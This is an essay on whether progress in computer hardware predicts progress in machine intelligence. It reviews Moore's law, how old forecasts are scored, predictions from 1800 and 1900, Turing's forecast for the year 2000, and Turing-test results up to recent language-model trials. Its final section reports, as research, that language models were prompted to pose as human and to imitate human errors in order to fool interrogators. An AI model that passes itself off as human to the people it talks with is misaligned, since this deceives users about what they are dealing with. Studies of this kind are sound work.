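# Does progress in computer hardware predict progress in machine intelligence? The record of forecasts about the year 2000

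## What was forecast and how forecasts are scored

Since 1950, scientists, engineers and writers have tried to predict when intelligent machines would arrive by extrapolating trends in computer memory or speed, and they most often chose the year 2000. Turing made the best-known of these forecasts, and one of the earliest, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He predicted that in about fifty years people would be able to program computers with a memory of about a billion bits to do well at the imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by text alone. By 2000, ordinary desktop computers had that much memory, but no program that year played the game as well as Turing expected.

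Turing's sentence contained two kinds of prediction. A hardware forecast predicts how much memory or computing speed will exist, or what it will cost, by a given date. An intelligence forecast predicts that a machine will do a stated mental task, or match people in general, by a given date. Turing's hardware forecast came true on time, but his intelligence forecast did not. We need to check how the many similar forecasts turned out to tell whether that was bad luck or the usual pattern.

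### Units and doubling times

The basic unit of memory is the bit, which is either 0 or 1. Eight bits make a byte, enough for one letter of English text. Turing defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which equals the number of bits it can store. A wheel with three positions has a capacity of about 1.6 bits. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits, or about 20 kilobytes. The billion bits in Turing's forecast equal 125 megabytes.

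Earlier writers measured speed in MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one step of a program, such as adding the number in one memory position to the number in another. MIPS is a loose measure because machines differ in how much they do in one step. Turing noted that some could multiply two ten-digit numbers in one operation, while others could only do something like write down a 0. Engineers now rate supercomputers and AI chips in arithmetic operations per second, but these operations also differ, so the research group Epoch AI compares chips by multiplying each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles.

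Price-performance is the amount of computing that a fixed sum of money buys. To measure it, Epoch AI adds up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and divides by what buyers paid, corrected for inflation. Between 2023 and 2025, price-performance grew by about 49% a year, a doubling time of 1.7 years. It grew at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then at roughly 100%, as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. A trend fitted only to the slower period would have given a doubling time of about twelve years.

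Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal over the spans that these forecasters had in mind. A quantity that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(*n*/*T*) in *n* years, which gives:

| Doubling time | Doublings in 50 years | Growth over 50 years | Years to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 33.3 | about 11 billion times | 30 |
| 2 years | 25 | about 34 million times | 40 |
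| 3 years | 16.7 | about 100,000 times | 60 |

All three rates have had reputable support. Our World in Data gives 1.5 years as the doubling time of computers' capacity from 1975 to 2009. Two years is the usual doubling time given for the number of components on a chip. Pat Gelsinger gave the three-year figure when he was chief executive of Intel, according to EMSNow's *Intel's CEO says Moore's Law is slowing to a three-year cadence*.

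The amounts in the table differ by a factor of 100,000, but the dates in its last column differ by only thirty years. When growth is exponential, forecasters can disagree widely about how much computing a mind requires and still name dates that are fairly close. Someone who underestimates the hardware needed for a task by a factor of a thousand is wrong by ten doublings, which is twenty years at the two-year rate.

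### Moore's law

Most hardware forecasts since the 1960s rely on Moore's law, which people quote in several versions. The original comes from *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965), a trade magazine article by Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor and later co-founded Intel. His argument was about cost. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. At any given time, then, the cost per component is lowest at a particular number of components per chip. In 1965 that number was about 50. Moore observed that it had roughly doubled every year, and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975.

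Moore based his forecast on a line through only five points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The forecast still did well. Moore expected ten doublings over the decade and there were nine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips*, so his forecast was too high by a factor of two.

Ten years later, to see whether the trend could last, Moore (1975) split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design, mainly packing components into space previously used for wiring and insulation. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, but little empty space was left to fill, so Moore expected only one more factor of four from cleverer design.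 He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade.

The popular figure of 18 months is a separate claim about overall chip performance, which the Alignment Forum's *Moore's Law* traces to another Intel executive, David House. Mollick (2006) found it odd that people had called the law "the only stable ruler" in a changing industry, since Moore had changed the rate after just ten years. The rate has since changed again. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) used processor transistor counts from 1975 to 2025 to show that growth is slowing.

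### Three claims inside one forecast

Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip. To predict from it when a thinking machine will arrive, a forecaster has to make up to three claims: that hardware growth can be forecast, that a certain amount of hardware is enough for a certain ability, and that ability rises in step with hardware. Any one of these can be true while the others are false, though people often treat them as a single claim.

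The claim that hardware growth can be forecast is the easiest to test, because anyone can try a forecasting method on historical data. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?* for 53 technologies, including transistors, memory chips and hard disks. For each past year, they measured the average rate of change over the previous five years, extended it up to twenty years ahead and compared the result with what happened. This produced 6,391 forecasts.

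Their model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. If *K* is the typical size of a year's departure from trend and *m* the number of past yearly changes used, the expected squared error *t* years ahead is *K*²(*t* + *t*²/*m*). The *t* term comes from the accumulation of yearly shocks. The *t*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend, and it dominates over long spans. For transistors, cost fell by about 39% a year and *K* was 0.24. With five years of data and a twenty-year horizon, the typical error is then a factor of about 11, which is small next to the expected fall in cost, a factor of about 22,000. An error of that size means misdating when transistors reach a given cost by roughly five years.

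Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors grew much as the model predicts, once they allowed for good years tending to follow good years. This is strong support for hardware forecasting, with two reservations. First, they began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1950 could not have known which technologies to drop. Second, their main results cover forecasts only up to twenty years ahead. Lifting that limit made very little difference, but their longest computer hardware record, for transistors, covers only 38 years, too short to test a fifty-year forecast like Turing's. Other tests are shorter still. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of such methods, describes one in which Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to processors from 1970 to 2014,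 and the next four years fell within their forecast range. If hardware stayed outside its forecast range for a long stretch, that would count against the claim that its progress can be forecast.

It is much harder to test whether a given amount of hardware is enough for a given ability. Turing's version required adequate storage and speed, but also "an appropriate programme". If a machine has the stated hardware but lacks the ability, the hardware may be insufficient, or nobody may have found the right program. A single success, however, would show that the hardware is enough. If somebody in 2020 wrote a program that did the task on a computer from 2000, the hardware estimate would have been right and only the date wrong.

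Some forecasters also claim that the stated amount of computing is necessary. A single program that does the task on a smaller machine refutes this claim. For modern AI, forecasters must also specify which computing they count, since training a model takes far more than running it once.

The claim that ability rises in step with hardware is the boldest of the three, because it promises a steady return: each doubling of computing should bring a similar gain. Long periods of fast hardware growth and flat ability would count against it, and so would sudden gains on unchanged machines. Recent figures point both ways. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has grown fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, and scores on an index that combines many tests have climbed steadily too. But the best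 scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared, against 6 points a year for models without such training. A change of method more than doubled the pace. (Reasoning models also use more computing each time they answer, which training compute leaves out, so some of the gain may be hardware after all.)

One way to separate the effects of better hardware and better methods is to hold ability fixed. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that gives the same result with less computing. It starts with the fall in the cost of running openly available models at a given level of performance, then divides out the fall in hardware prices. The larger the resulting estimate, the less hardware trends alone can predict when machines will reach a given ability.

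### Marking old forecasts right or wrong

Scoring an old forecast requires being able to tell whether it came true. Luke Muehlhauser looked into this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation that wanted to know how far to trust predictions ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he concluded that we can learn little from past forecasting exercises, mostly because of how people made and recorded the forecasts.

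Much of the difficulty in scoring forecasts comes from vague wording. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to score, but a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is almost impossible to score. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or if it beat people at chess. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users.

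Even a precisely worded forecast can be hard to score, because the records may be missing. A forecast from 1980 predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people in 2000. Researchers paid by Open Philanthropy to check such predictions found two sources, but neither gave a figure for 2000, so they had to guess. Many of the original forecasters had no plan to check their own forecasts, so they also had little reason to be careful.

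Scoring a forecaster also depends on how confident they said they were. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if they stated 50% confidence and badly if they stated 90%, but most long-range forecasters stated no confidence level. When forecasts include probabilities, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

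Even a good score means little without a baseline, a simple rule to compare it with. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Over 25 years the answer was yes for 5 of 42 questions, so answering "no" every time would have given a hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true, of 88%. The specialists beat both that rule and the non-specialists. On changes to national borders, specialists were no better than anyone else. So some things are predictable 25 years ahead, but a raw hit rate does not show which. The same caution applies to the published scores for the list of inventions that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener expected by 2000.

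Most arguments about long-range forecasting don't include a hit rate. Muehlhauser found that believers and doubters instead list famous successes or failures that support their view. Computing has many examples of both. Moore's 1965 article predicted home computers, while Ken Olsen, who led the computer maker DEC, doubted that anyone needed one. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* uses Olsen's view to show that experts can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

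Whether a forecast is scored as right can depend on how the judge interprets it. Suppose an engineer wrote in 1970, "By 2000, computers will read handwriting." Suppose also that post-office machines could read most handwritten addresses by 1990, but no program could read ordinary personal letters until 2008. A judge would mark the forecast right if reading addresses was enough, but wrong if computers also had to read letters.

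Another rule treats the forecast as meaning that the event will first happen in about 2000. The follow-up study that Open Philanthropy commissioned applied this rule to every forecast, with some odd results. If the judges allow an error of 30% of the forecast's thirty-year span, or nine years, both verdicts are reversed. The forecast is now wrong for addresses, which came ten years early, and right for letters, which came eight years late. The score would also depend on the engineer's confidence. A wrong forecast receives a Brier penalty of 0.36 at 60% confidence and 0.90 at 95%, but the engineer, like most of the real forecasters, never gave a probability.

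## Forecasts made around 1800 and 1900

People predicted what machines would do long before there was any computer memory or speed to extrapolate. These older forecasts show how well people extended other trends over fifty or a hundred years and whether any of them foresaw the computer, but they can't be used to test whether hardware predicts intelligence.

### Steam engines and human progress

The French writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier set his novel *Deux mille quatre cent quarante* (1771) in the year 2440, so nobody can check its forecasts against events for another four centuries. The exact date seems to have mattered little, because the English translation of 1772 was titled *Memoirs of the Year Two Thousand Five Hundred*.

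The physician and poet Erasmus Darwin, Charles Darwin's grandfather, predicted in *The Botanic Garden* (1791) that steam would soon "drag the slow barge, or drive the rapid car" and carry flying chariots full of passengers or soldiers. He was more cautious in his prose notes to the poem. James Watt and Matthew Boulton had already used improved steam engines to raise water from mines, blow air into furnaces, grind corn and stamp coins, and Darwin thought the same engine might in time move barges and carriages. He ruled out balloons for heavy loads. He thought convenient flight would need steam "or some other explosive material", which people would probably discover within half a century.

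Steam-powered boats and carriages came quickly. Robert Fulton started a commercial steamboat service on the Hudson in 1807, and the first public railway to use steam locomotives opened in England in 1825. Flight took more than twice the half century Darwin allowed, which ended in 1841. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, with an engine driven by small explosions of petrol and air. Darwin also suggested that cheap gunpowder might replace steam for driving machinery, but it never did. His forecasts were most accurate for uses closest to what steam engines already did.

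Darwin's notes even describe Boulton's coining machinery near Birmingham, which automatically counted the coins it struck. Darwin praised the count as "unerring" but predicted nothing from it.

*10th Epoch. Future Progress of Man*, by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, is more about society than about engines. It is the last chapter of a history of human progress that appeared in 1795, after his death. Condorcet expected farmers to grow more food on less land, machines to save labour, and medicine to end contagious disease. Lives would keep getting longer, with no limit that anyone could name. Funds based on mortality tables would support widows and the old, women would have equal rights, and nations would come to regard war as a crime. Much of this has happened in richer countries, including the higher farm yields, the pensions and the longer lives. Contagious disease and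 war persist, but Condorcet gave no dates, so their persistence doesn't prove him wrong.

Condorcet came close to the subject of machine intelligence in one passage, where he thought that the human intellect might stay exactly as strong as it was while its tools improved. He wrote that a young man leaving school in the 1790s might know more mathematics than Newton had, because teachers had found shorter proofs and better notation. He also hoped for tables that would show many facts at a glance, and for a universal language of signs, like algebra, that would make error "almost impossible". In today's terms, he forecast better methods on unchanged hardware, the human brain, with people still doing all the reasoning.

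Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman, attacked this optimism in 1798. The population of the United States had doubled in 25 years, and Malthus argued that any population would do the same if nothing checked it, while food could at best grow by a fixed amount every 25 years. After a century of unchecked growth, Britain's seven million people would become 112 million, with food for only 35 million. Malthus expected the population to stay below 112 million because misery and vice must always hold it down to what the food supply allowed. He concluded that the mass of people could never live in lasting comfort.

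Malthus also calculated that after 225 years the world's population would have grown 512-fold and its food supply tenfold. By 2023, when those 225 years ended, population had grown about eightfold, less than his limit for food, and people on average ate better than in 1798. Farmers had raised output faster than he thought possible, and couples in many countries had chosen to have fewer children. Malthus had dismissed Condorcet's prediction that people would limit births.

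Malthus's one strong argument against Condorcet was that a limit can exist even if nobody knows where it is, and this applies to any extrapolation. Condorcet had inferred that lifespans could grow without limit because nobody could say where the limit was. Malthus replied that nobody could say how large a carnation might grow either, yet anyone could safely say it would never be as large as a cabbage.

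His own doubling time is an example. The population of the United States grew from 5.3 million in 1800 to 76 million in 1900, doubling every 26 years, almost exactly the rate he had used. Over the next century it doubled about every 53 years. At the earlier rate, the population would have been more than a billion in 2000, but it was 281 million.

### Lovelace on the Analytical Engine

Between these two groups of forecasters, Ada Lovelace did describe a general-purpose computer. In 1843 she translated a French article about the Analytical Engine, the second of two calculating machines that the English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed, and added long notes. Her *Notes by the Translator* begins by explaining how the two machines differed.

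The first machine, the Difference Engine, could only add. It had seven columns of discs, and the number on each column could be added to the next, so that six additions produced the next entry in a mathematical table. The Analytical Engine was to add, subtract, multiply and divide, in whatever order a set of punched cards specified. Babbage borrowed the cards from the Jacquard loom, which used them to weave patterns. A separate part of the machine held the numbers. To give the engine a new task, its operator would change only the cards.

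Lovelace reasoned that if the operations did not depend on what the numbers stood for, the engine "might act upon other things besides number", provided that someone could express the relations between those things as rules it could follow. For example, given suitable rules of harmony, it might compose pieces of music of any length or complexity. She knew of nobody who had previously proposed such an engine as a practical possibility, "any more than the idea of a thinking or of ...".

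She was just as clear about the engine's limits. Its powers would extend as far as people's knowledge of mathematical analysis, and the cards could give it wrong orders even if the mechanism worked perfectly. In her last note, Note G, she warned against "exaggerated ideas" of what the engine could do, because it could not originate anything and could only carry out what people knew how to order. The note also contains a diagram of a procedure for computing the Bernoulli numbers. *Ada Lovelace* (2012), which reprints the note, points out that many people call this diagram the first computer program.

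Nobody ever built a full-scale Analytical Engine, according to *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes*. General-purpose electronic computers arrived in the 1940s, about a century after Lovelace wrote, and in 1956 one at the University of Illinois composed a string quartet. Lovelace did not say when any of this would happen or how large or fast a machine would have to be. She thought the engine's abilities would depend on what people knew how to tell it to do, which hardware trends do not measure.

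### Watkins's list for 2001

The best-known forecasts of 1900 come from *What May Happen in the Next Hundred Years* (1900), an article in the *Ladies' Home Journal*, an American women's magazine. John Elfreth Watkins Jr., a civil engineer, wrote it after asking "the wisest and most careful men" in American science and learning to predict developments in their own fields. He did not name any of them.

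A simple count of his correct predictions would not mean much. As the Long Now Foundation points out, each numbered prediction is a collection of loosely related ideas. In one, he predicted that Americans would grow taller, live to fifty, move to the suburbs and commute for a penny, and that building houses in blocks would become illegal. The total depends on whether a judge marks that as one prediction or five.

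Watkins's most accurate predictions were about sending pictures and sound over long distances. He expected newspapers to print photographs of a battle in China within an hour, and cameras to send live scenes, with sound, to screens thousands of miles away. A husband in the middle of the Atlantic would talk by wireless telephone to his wife in Chicago, and callers would connect without an operator. All of this was ordinary by 2001, as were two other things he predicted, refrigerated transport of fruit from the southern hemisphere in winter and doctors watching a living heart beat inside the chest.

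Other predictions were partly right. Watkins expected households to buy ready-cooked meals from large central kitchens, which describes takeaway food fairly well, but he also expected the meals to arrive by pneumatic tube and the dirty dishes to be sent back for washing. Automobiles replaced working horses, as he predicted, but cities did not become silent. He thought American life expectancy would rise from 35 years to 50. Both figures were too low, since it was already about 48 in 1900 and had reached 77 by 2000.

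His worst misses were political and biological. He predicted that Nicaragua and then Mexico would ask to join the United States, and that many South and Central American republics would vote to join. The United States had taken Hawaii, Puerto Rico and the Philippines in 1898, and Watkins's experts seem to have assumed that it would keep adding territory this way. It didn't, and the Philippines became independent in 1946. He also wrongly predicted that people would exterminate mosquitoes and rats, drop C, X and Q from the alphabet, and grow strawberries the size of apples.

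Two magazines have since checked the list and disagree about several predictions. Mental Floss' *Fact Check* reviewed it item by item, while The Saturday Evening Post sorted a selection into wrong, partly wrong and correct.

| Prediction | Mental Floss | The Saturday Evening Post |
|---|---|---|
| Express trains at 150 miles an hour | Right: Amtrak's top speed is 150 | Partly wrong: fast trains run, but not in the United States |
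| Cars cheaper than horses were in 1900 | Wrong: $20,355 for an average new car, about $1,166 for a horse | Just true: a horse cost about $6,400, enough for a cheap new import |
| Americans one to two inches taller | Too low: men worldwide grew four inches | Right: American men grew two to three inches |
| Ready-cooked meals | Right: takeaway food | Wrong: no tubes, no returned dishes |

Most of these disagreements come from the choice of comparison. Mental Floss used the price of an average horse in 1895, $60, and the Post used the price of a work horse in 1900, $225 to $250. Both judged the train forecasts leniently. Watkins predicted that ordinary trains would run at 120 miles an hour and that express trains would cross the continent in a day and a night, but Amtrak takes about three days.

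Watkins also predicted "To England in two days", by which he meant electric ships skimming over the water on a film of air. He thought airships would never compete successfully with ships for passengers. The columnist Steve Mirsky, joking in *Scientific American*, counted the two-day crossing as close enough because the flight takes six hours, but it looks close only when compared with air travel, which Watkins was wrong about.

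### Other forecasts from the same years

Around 1900 Jean-Marc Côté and other French artists drew a series of cards, some of them postcards, showing life in the year 2000, with winged firemen, a machine that scrubs floors and a bus pulled by a whale. In one classroom scene a teacher drops books into a grinder, a boy turns the handle, and wires carry the contents to headsets on the pupils. Few people saw the cards at the time, but they became well known after the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov published them in a book in 1986.

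H. G. Wells made a more serious attempt in *Anticipations* (1901). The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction* reports that Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, judged about 80% of the book's dozens of predictions at least partly right and 60% extremely accurate. Wells expected most people to travel in private road vehicles, railways to carry heavy freight, cities to spread, and machines to dominate war. He gave the aeroplane only a footnote, predicted that New York's population would reach 40 million, about twice the real figure, and apparently never considered that nearly as many women as men might go out to work.

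Most predictions made that winter were poor and have been forgotten. ABC News' *1900 Predictions of the 20th Century* (2000) collected examples from the newspapers of December 1900 and January 1901. Scientists expected to talk to Martians, who might look like giant dragonflies. The Secretary of the Navy thought that war would be abolished. But Henry Litchfield West, a newspaper writer, predicted in the *Washington Post* that aircraft would carry passengers between large cities on fixed schedules, which was more accurate than what Watkins's experts predicted about air travel.

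### How much foresight was there?

A less selected sample of forecasts gets a lower score than Crabtree gave Wells. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions made by Americans in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Technical expertise in general helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular field didn't help at all, which casts doubt on Watkins's method of asking each man about his own subject.

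Choosing the most famous lists afterwards can make ordinary guessing look like foresight. Suppose twenty people each make ten unrelated predictions, and each prediction has a 40% chance of coming true. The average list will have four hits, but the chance that at least one list will have seven or more is about two in three. If magazines reprint only that list a century later, its author will seem to have had unusual foresight. Watkins's article may owe some of its reputation to this. Language Log's *A language of condensed words expressing condensed ideas* rates the article as better prediction than most science fiction, and Open Culture's *Futurist from 1901 Describes the World of 2001* (2020) notes that it resurfaced on the internet only a few years earlier.

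People often defend old forecasts by saying they got the function right and the mechanism wrong. Open Culture counts Watkins's forecast of hot and cold air from spigots as a partial hit for this reason, since people got air conditioning instead. That seems fair, because cooling a whole house at will was new. The defence fails for his forecast of parcels delivered by pneumatic tube. Shops in 1900 already delivered by wagon, so the tube was the only new part of the forecast, and that part did not come true.

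Extending trends worked better, at least for direction. Watkins noted that photographs already travelled short distances by telegraph, and he predicted that they would travel farther. He was also right that Americans would become more numerous, taller and longer-lived, but his amounts were less reliable. He expected 350 to 500 million people in America and its possessions, whereas the United States had 285 million in 2001. His figure for lifespan was far too low. He also expected the territorial gains of 1898 to continue, and he was entirely wrong about the political map of the Americas. Wise found that forecasters did significantly worse on the effects of technology than on the technology itself. Watkins's prediction that cities full of automobiles would be silent fits that finding.

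Forecasters could not extend a trend in computing that they had not noticed. Watkins's list contains no calculating machines. The closest entry is the automatic telephone exchange, which took over one narrow clerical job, and a few such exchanges were already running. Yet the Census Office had used Herman Hollerith's punched-card machines to count the 1890 census, and Lovelace's account of a machine that could work on more than numbers had been in print for 57 years when Watkins wrote. The roboticist Hans Moravec later estimated that calculating speed rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940.

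## Turing's 1950 forecast for the year 2000

By 1950, forecasters of machine intelligence could reason from working computers, and Manchester University employed Turing to create and manage the software for one. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, a computer with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play the imitation game so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning.

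Turing's standard for his test was higher than the 30% in his forecast, although people often take the forecast to mean that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges. In the game as he first described it, a man pretends to be a woman, a real woman also answers, and the interrogator has to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the five minutes and the 70% belong only to his prediction about 2000. In modern versions, interrogators who cannot tell the machine from the person will choose the machine as the human half the time, whereas the forecast required only 30%.

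In the same paragraph, Turing also forecast that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". An opinion poll would have been a good way to score this forecast. Without one, the best evidence is that prominent people were still contradicting the idea. The philosopher John Searle had argued that a program could give perfect answers in Chinese without understanding the language, and the physicist Roger Penrose had written two books arguing that minds do things no computer can. Some years after 2000, The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* still described real progress towards artificial intelligence as doubtful. So the second forecast was wrong too, at least for the educated opinion Turing had in mind.

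### How Turing reached his numbers

Turing began with estimates of the brain's storage capacity, which ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits. He leaned towards the low end, and thought that people used only a very small part of this capacity for the higher kinds of thinking and most of it for remembering what they had seen. He would therefore be surprised if a machine needed more than 10^9 binary digits to play the imitation game, "at any rate against a blind man". That storage would have to hold everything the machine needed for conversation, including the program, and was half the 2 × 10^9 he gave for the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

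Turing saw little difficulty in building a memory of 10^9 digits. He thought engineers could already manage 10^7, so reaching 10^9 in fifty years would require a hundredfold increase, or one doubling every seven and a half years. Even starting from the 165,000 digits of the Manchester computer, one doubling every four years would be enough. Turing did not derive his date from a growth curve, although people often group him with later forecasters who did. He wrote only that advances in engineering would probably be adequate.

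Turing also thought that computers were probably fast enough already. The parts of a machine that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he expected this margin to cover any losses of speed elsewhere.

The remaining task was to write the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that about sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job, "if nothing went into the waste-paper basket". At that rate, sixty people would produce 1.1 billion digits in fifty years if they worked every day, or 900 million if they worked 300 days a year. If Turing was counting binary digits, as he did for the brain's storage, the program would roughly fill the machine's memory.

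This calculation does not explain the date, because the same work would take 120 programmers 25 years or 30 programmers a century. Nothing else in the paper requires 60 programmers, so Turing probably chose that number to fit the 50 years.

Turing suggested writing a much smaller program that worked like a child's mind, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and then educating it, rather than writing the whole program directly. He had taught one such machine a few things using punishments and rewards, but thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He expected a machine's teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

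Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view. He wrote that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and doing the experiment.

He gave different figures in later broadcasts. In a 1951 BBC talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he said that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. If he meant the Manchester machine in his 1950 paper, that minimum is about 2 megabytes, a sixtieth of his earlier figure. He compared the problem to writing about family life on Mars while stuck on a desert island. Getting more paper would be a technical or financial matter, but the writer still would not know what to write.

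In the talk, Turing still gave the end of the century as his date. But in a radio discussion in January 1952, he described a version of the test in which a jury asks the questions, and said that a machine would need at least a hundred years to stand a chance if the jury could ask anything. *Testing Turing's five minutes, parallel‐paired imitation game* treats this as a modified prediction, which would not come due until 2052.

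### Was the hardware there in 2000?

Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges wrote in 2002 that modern personal computers far surpassed the 10^9 bits of memory in Turing's forecast (*Alan Turing and the Turing Test*, published in 2008). How far depends on what counts as memory. Turing's count for the Manchester computer included a magnetic drum, which held about 94% of the digits, while the faster electronic tubes held only about 10,000. A drum did the job that a hard disk does now, so by his way of counting, the disk belongs in the total. Apple's cheapest iMac of 2000 had 64 megabytes of working memory, about half of Turing's figure, but its 7-gigabyte disk could hold 56 times his figure.

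Turing's argument about speed was weaker. He compared one part of a machine with one nerve cell and found the machine part a thousand times faster. But a brain has tens of billions of nerve cells working at the same time, while the Manchester computer carried out one instruction after another, and the faster parts do not make up for that. Their speed might still have been enough for a program that used only a small part of its memory to answer each question, which may be what Turing had in mind.

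### Contests from 1991 to 2014

For many years the main test of conversation programs was the Loebner Prize, funded by Hugh Loebner. According to *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, the first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. In the 2000 contest, the judges recognised the programs more easily than Turing had forecast for that year.

That result counts against Turing less than it might seem to, because the contest tested only the programs that a few entrants had written, and his prediction was about what people would be able to program. Many AI scientists found the test of little use. Salon (2003) quoted James Moor, the philosopher who organised the 2000 contest, as explaining that they worked on projects that had "nothing to do with human linguistic performance".

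In Guildford in 2003, nine judges held five-minute conversations with ten programs and two people, and the programs failed again, judging by the headline of ZDNet's *Bots fail to live up to Turing Test*. Kevin Warwick, who was a judge in 2001 and 2006, was disappointed by how little had changed, according to MIT Technology Review's *how to be human* (2006). Programs still could not keep a conversation going for long, and Loebner himself did not expect any to pass in his lifetime. If the number of components on a chip doubled every two years, it grew nearly sixfold between Warwick's two visits. This is evidence against the claim that ability rises in step with hardware, but it comes from a small group of entrants whose programs may not have needed faster machines.

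Smithsonian Magazine's *Man or Computer?* reports that the best program in 2008 fooled 3 of 12 judges. Fooling a fourth judge would have put it above the 30% in Turing's forecast.

Other programs had already passed that figure in trials less like Turing's game. At the first Loebner contest, which limited each program to one topic, 5 of 10 judges took PC Therapist for a person, and at a festival in India in 2011 about 59% of voters rated Cleverbot human. The best-known pass came at the Royal Society in London in June 2014, when Eugene Goostman persuaded 10 of 30 judges in five-minute conversations that it was human. Its programmers had given it the character of a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute odd English and gaps in knowledge to the boy's age and first language. Read literally, the result met the standard in Turing's forecast by a margin of one judge, 14 years late.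 But with only 30 judges, the program's true success rate could plausibly have been between 19% and 51%, and few people took the result to mean that machines could converse like adults.

### Experiments with large language models

Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, soon did much better. Wellyanto and colleagues describe an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model and guessed which it was. Players who chatted with a model guessed correctly 60% of the time. This is below the 70% maximum in Turing's forecast, but Turing allowed five minutes of questioning, and the players had no human to compare the model with.

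Jones and Bergen (2026) came closer to Turing's conditions in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, whose first results they released in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each of the 284 participants played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The analysis covered 1,023 games.

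The researchers told all the language models to convince the interrogator that they were human, and gave them the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games they also gave the model the persona of a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. For comparison they included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

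| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the real people did. Interrogators made the right identification in only 27% of its games, while Turing's forecast allowed up to 70%. Jones and Bergen count a model as passing only if interrogators do no better than chance, and both models needed the persona to meet that standard reliably. Turing's forecast was easier to satisfy. Even without a persona, both models fooled interrogators in at least 30% of games overall, though in slightly under 30% of games with the students.

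ELIZA's score is a reason for caution about the lower threshold of 30%. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, won 20 of 73 games among the Prolific participants, and two more wins would have put it above 30%. Some interrogators judged it to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. People who had never used a modern chatbot would presumably have judged it differently, so a program's score may depend on when the test takes place.

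Turing's sample questions were about a sonnet, a sum and a chess position, but the interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. Turing had foreseen some of this, since he expected a machine to make deliberate errors in arithmetic because perfect accuracy would give it away.

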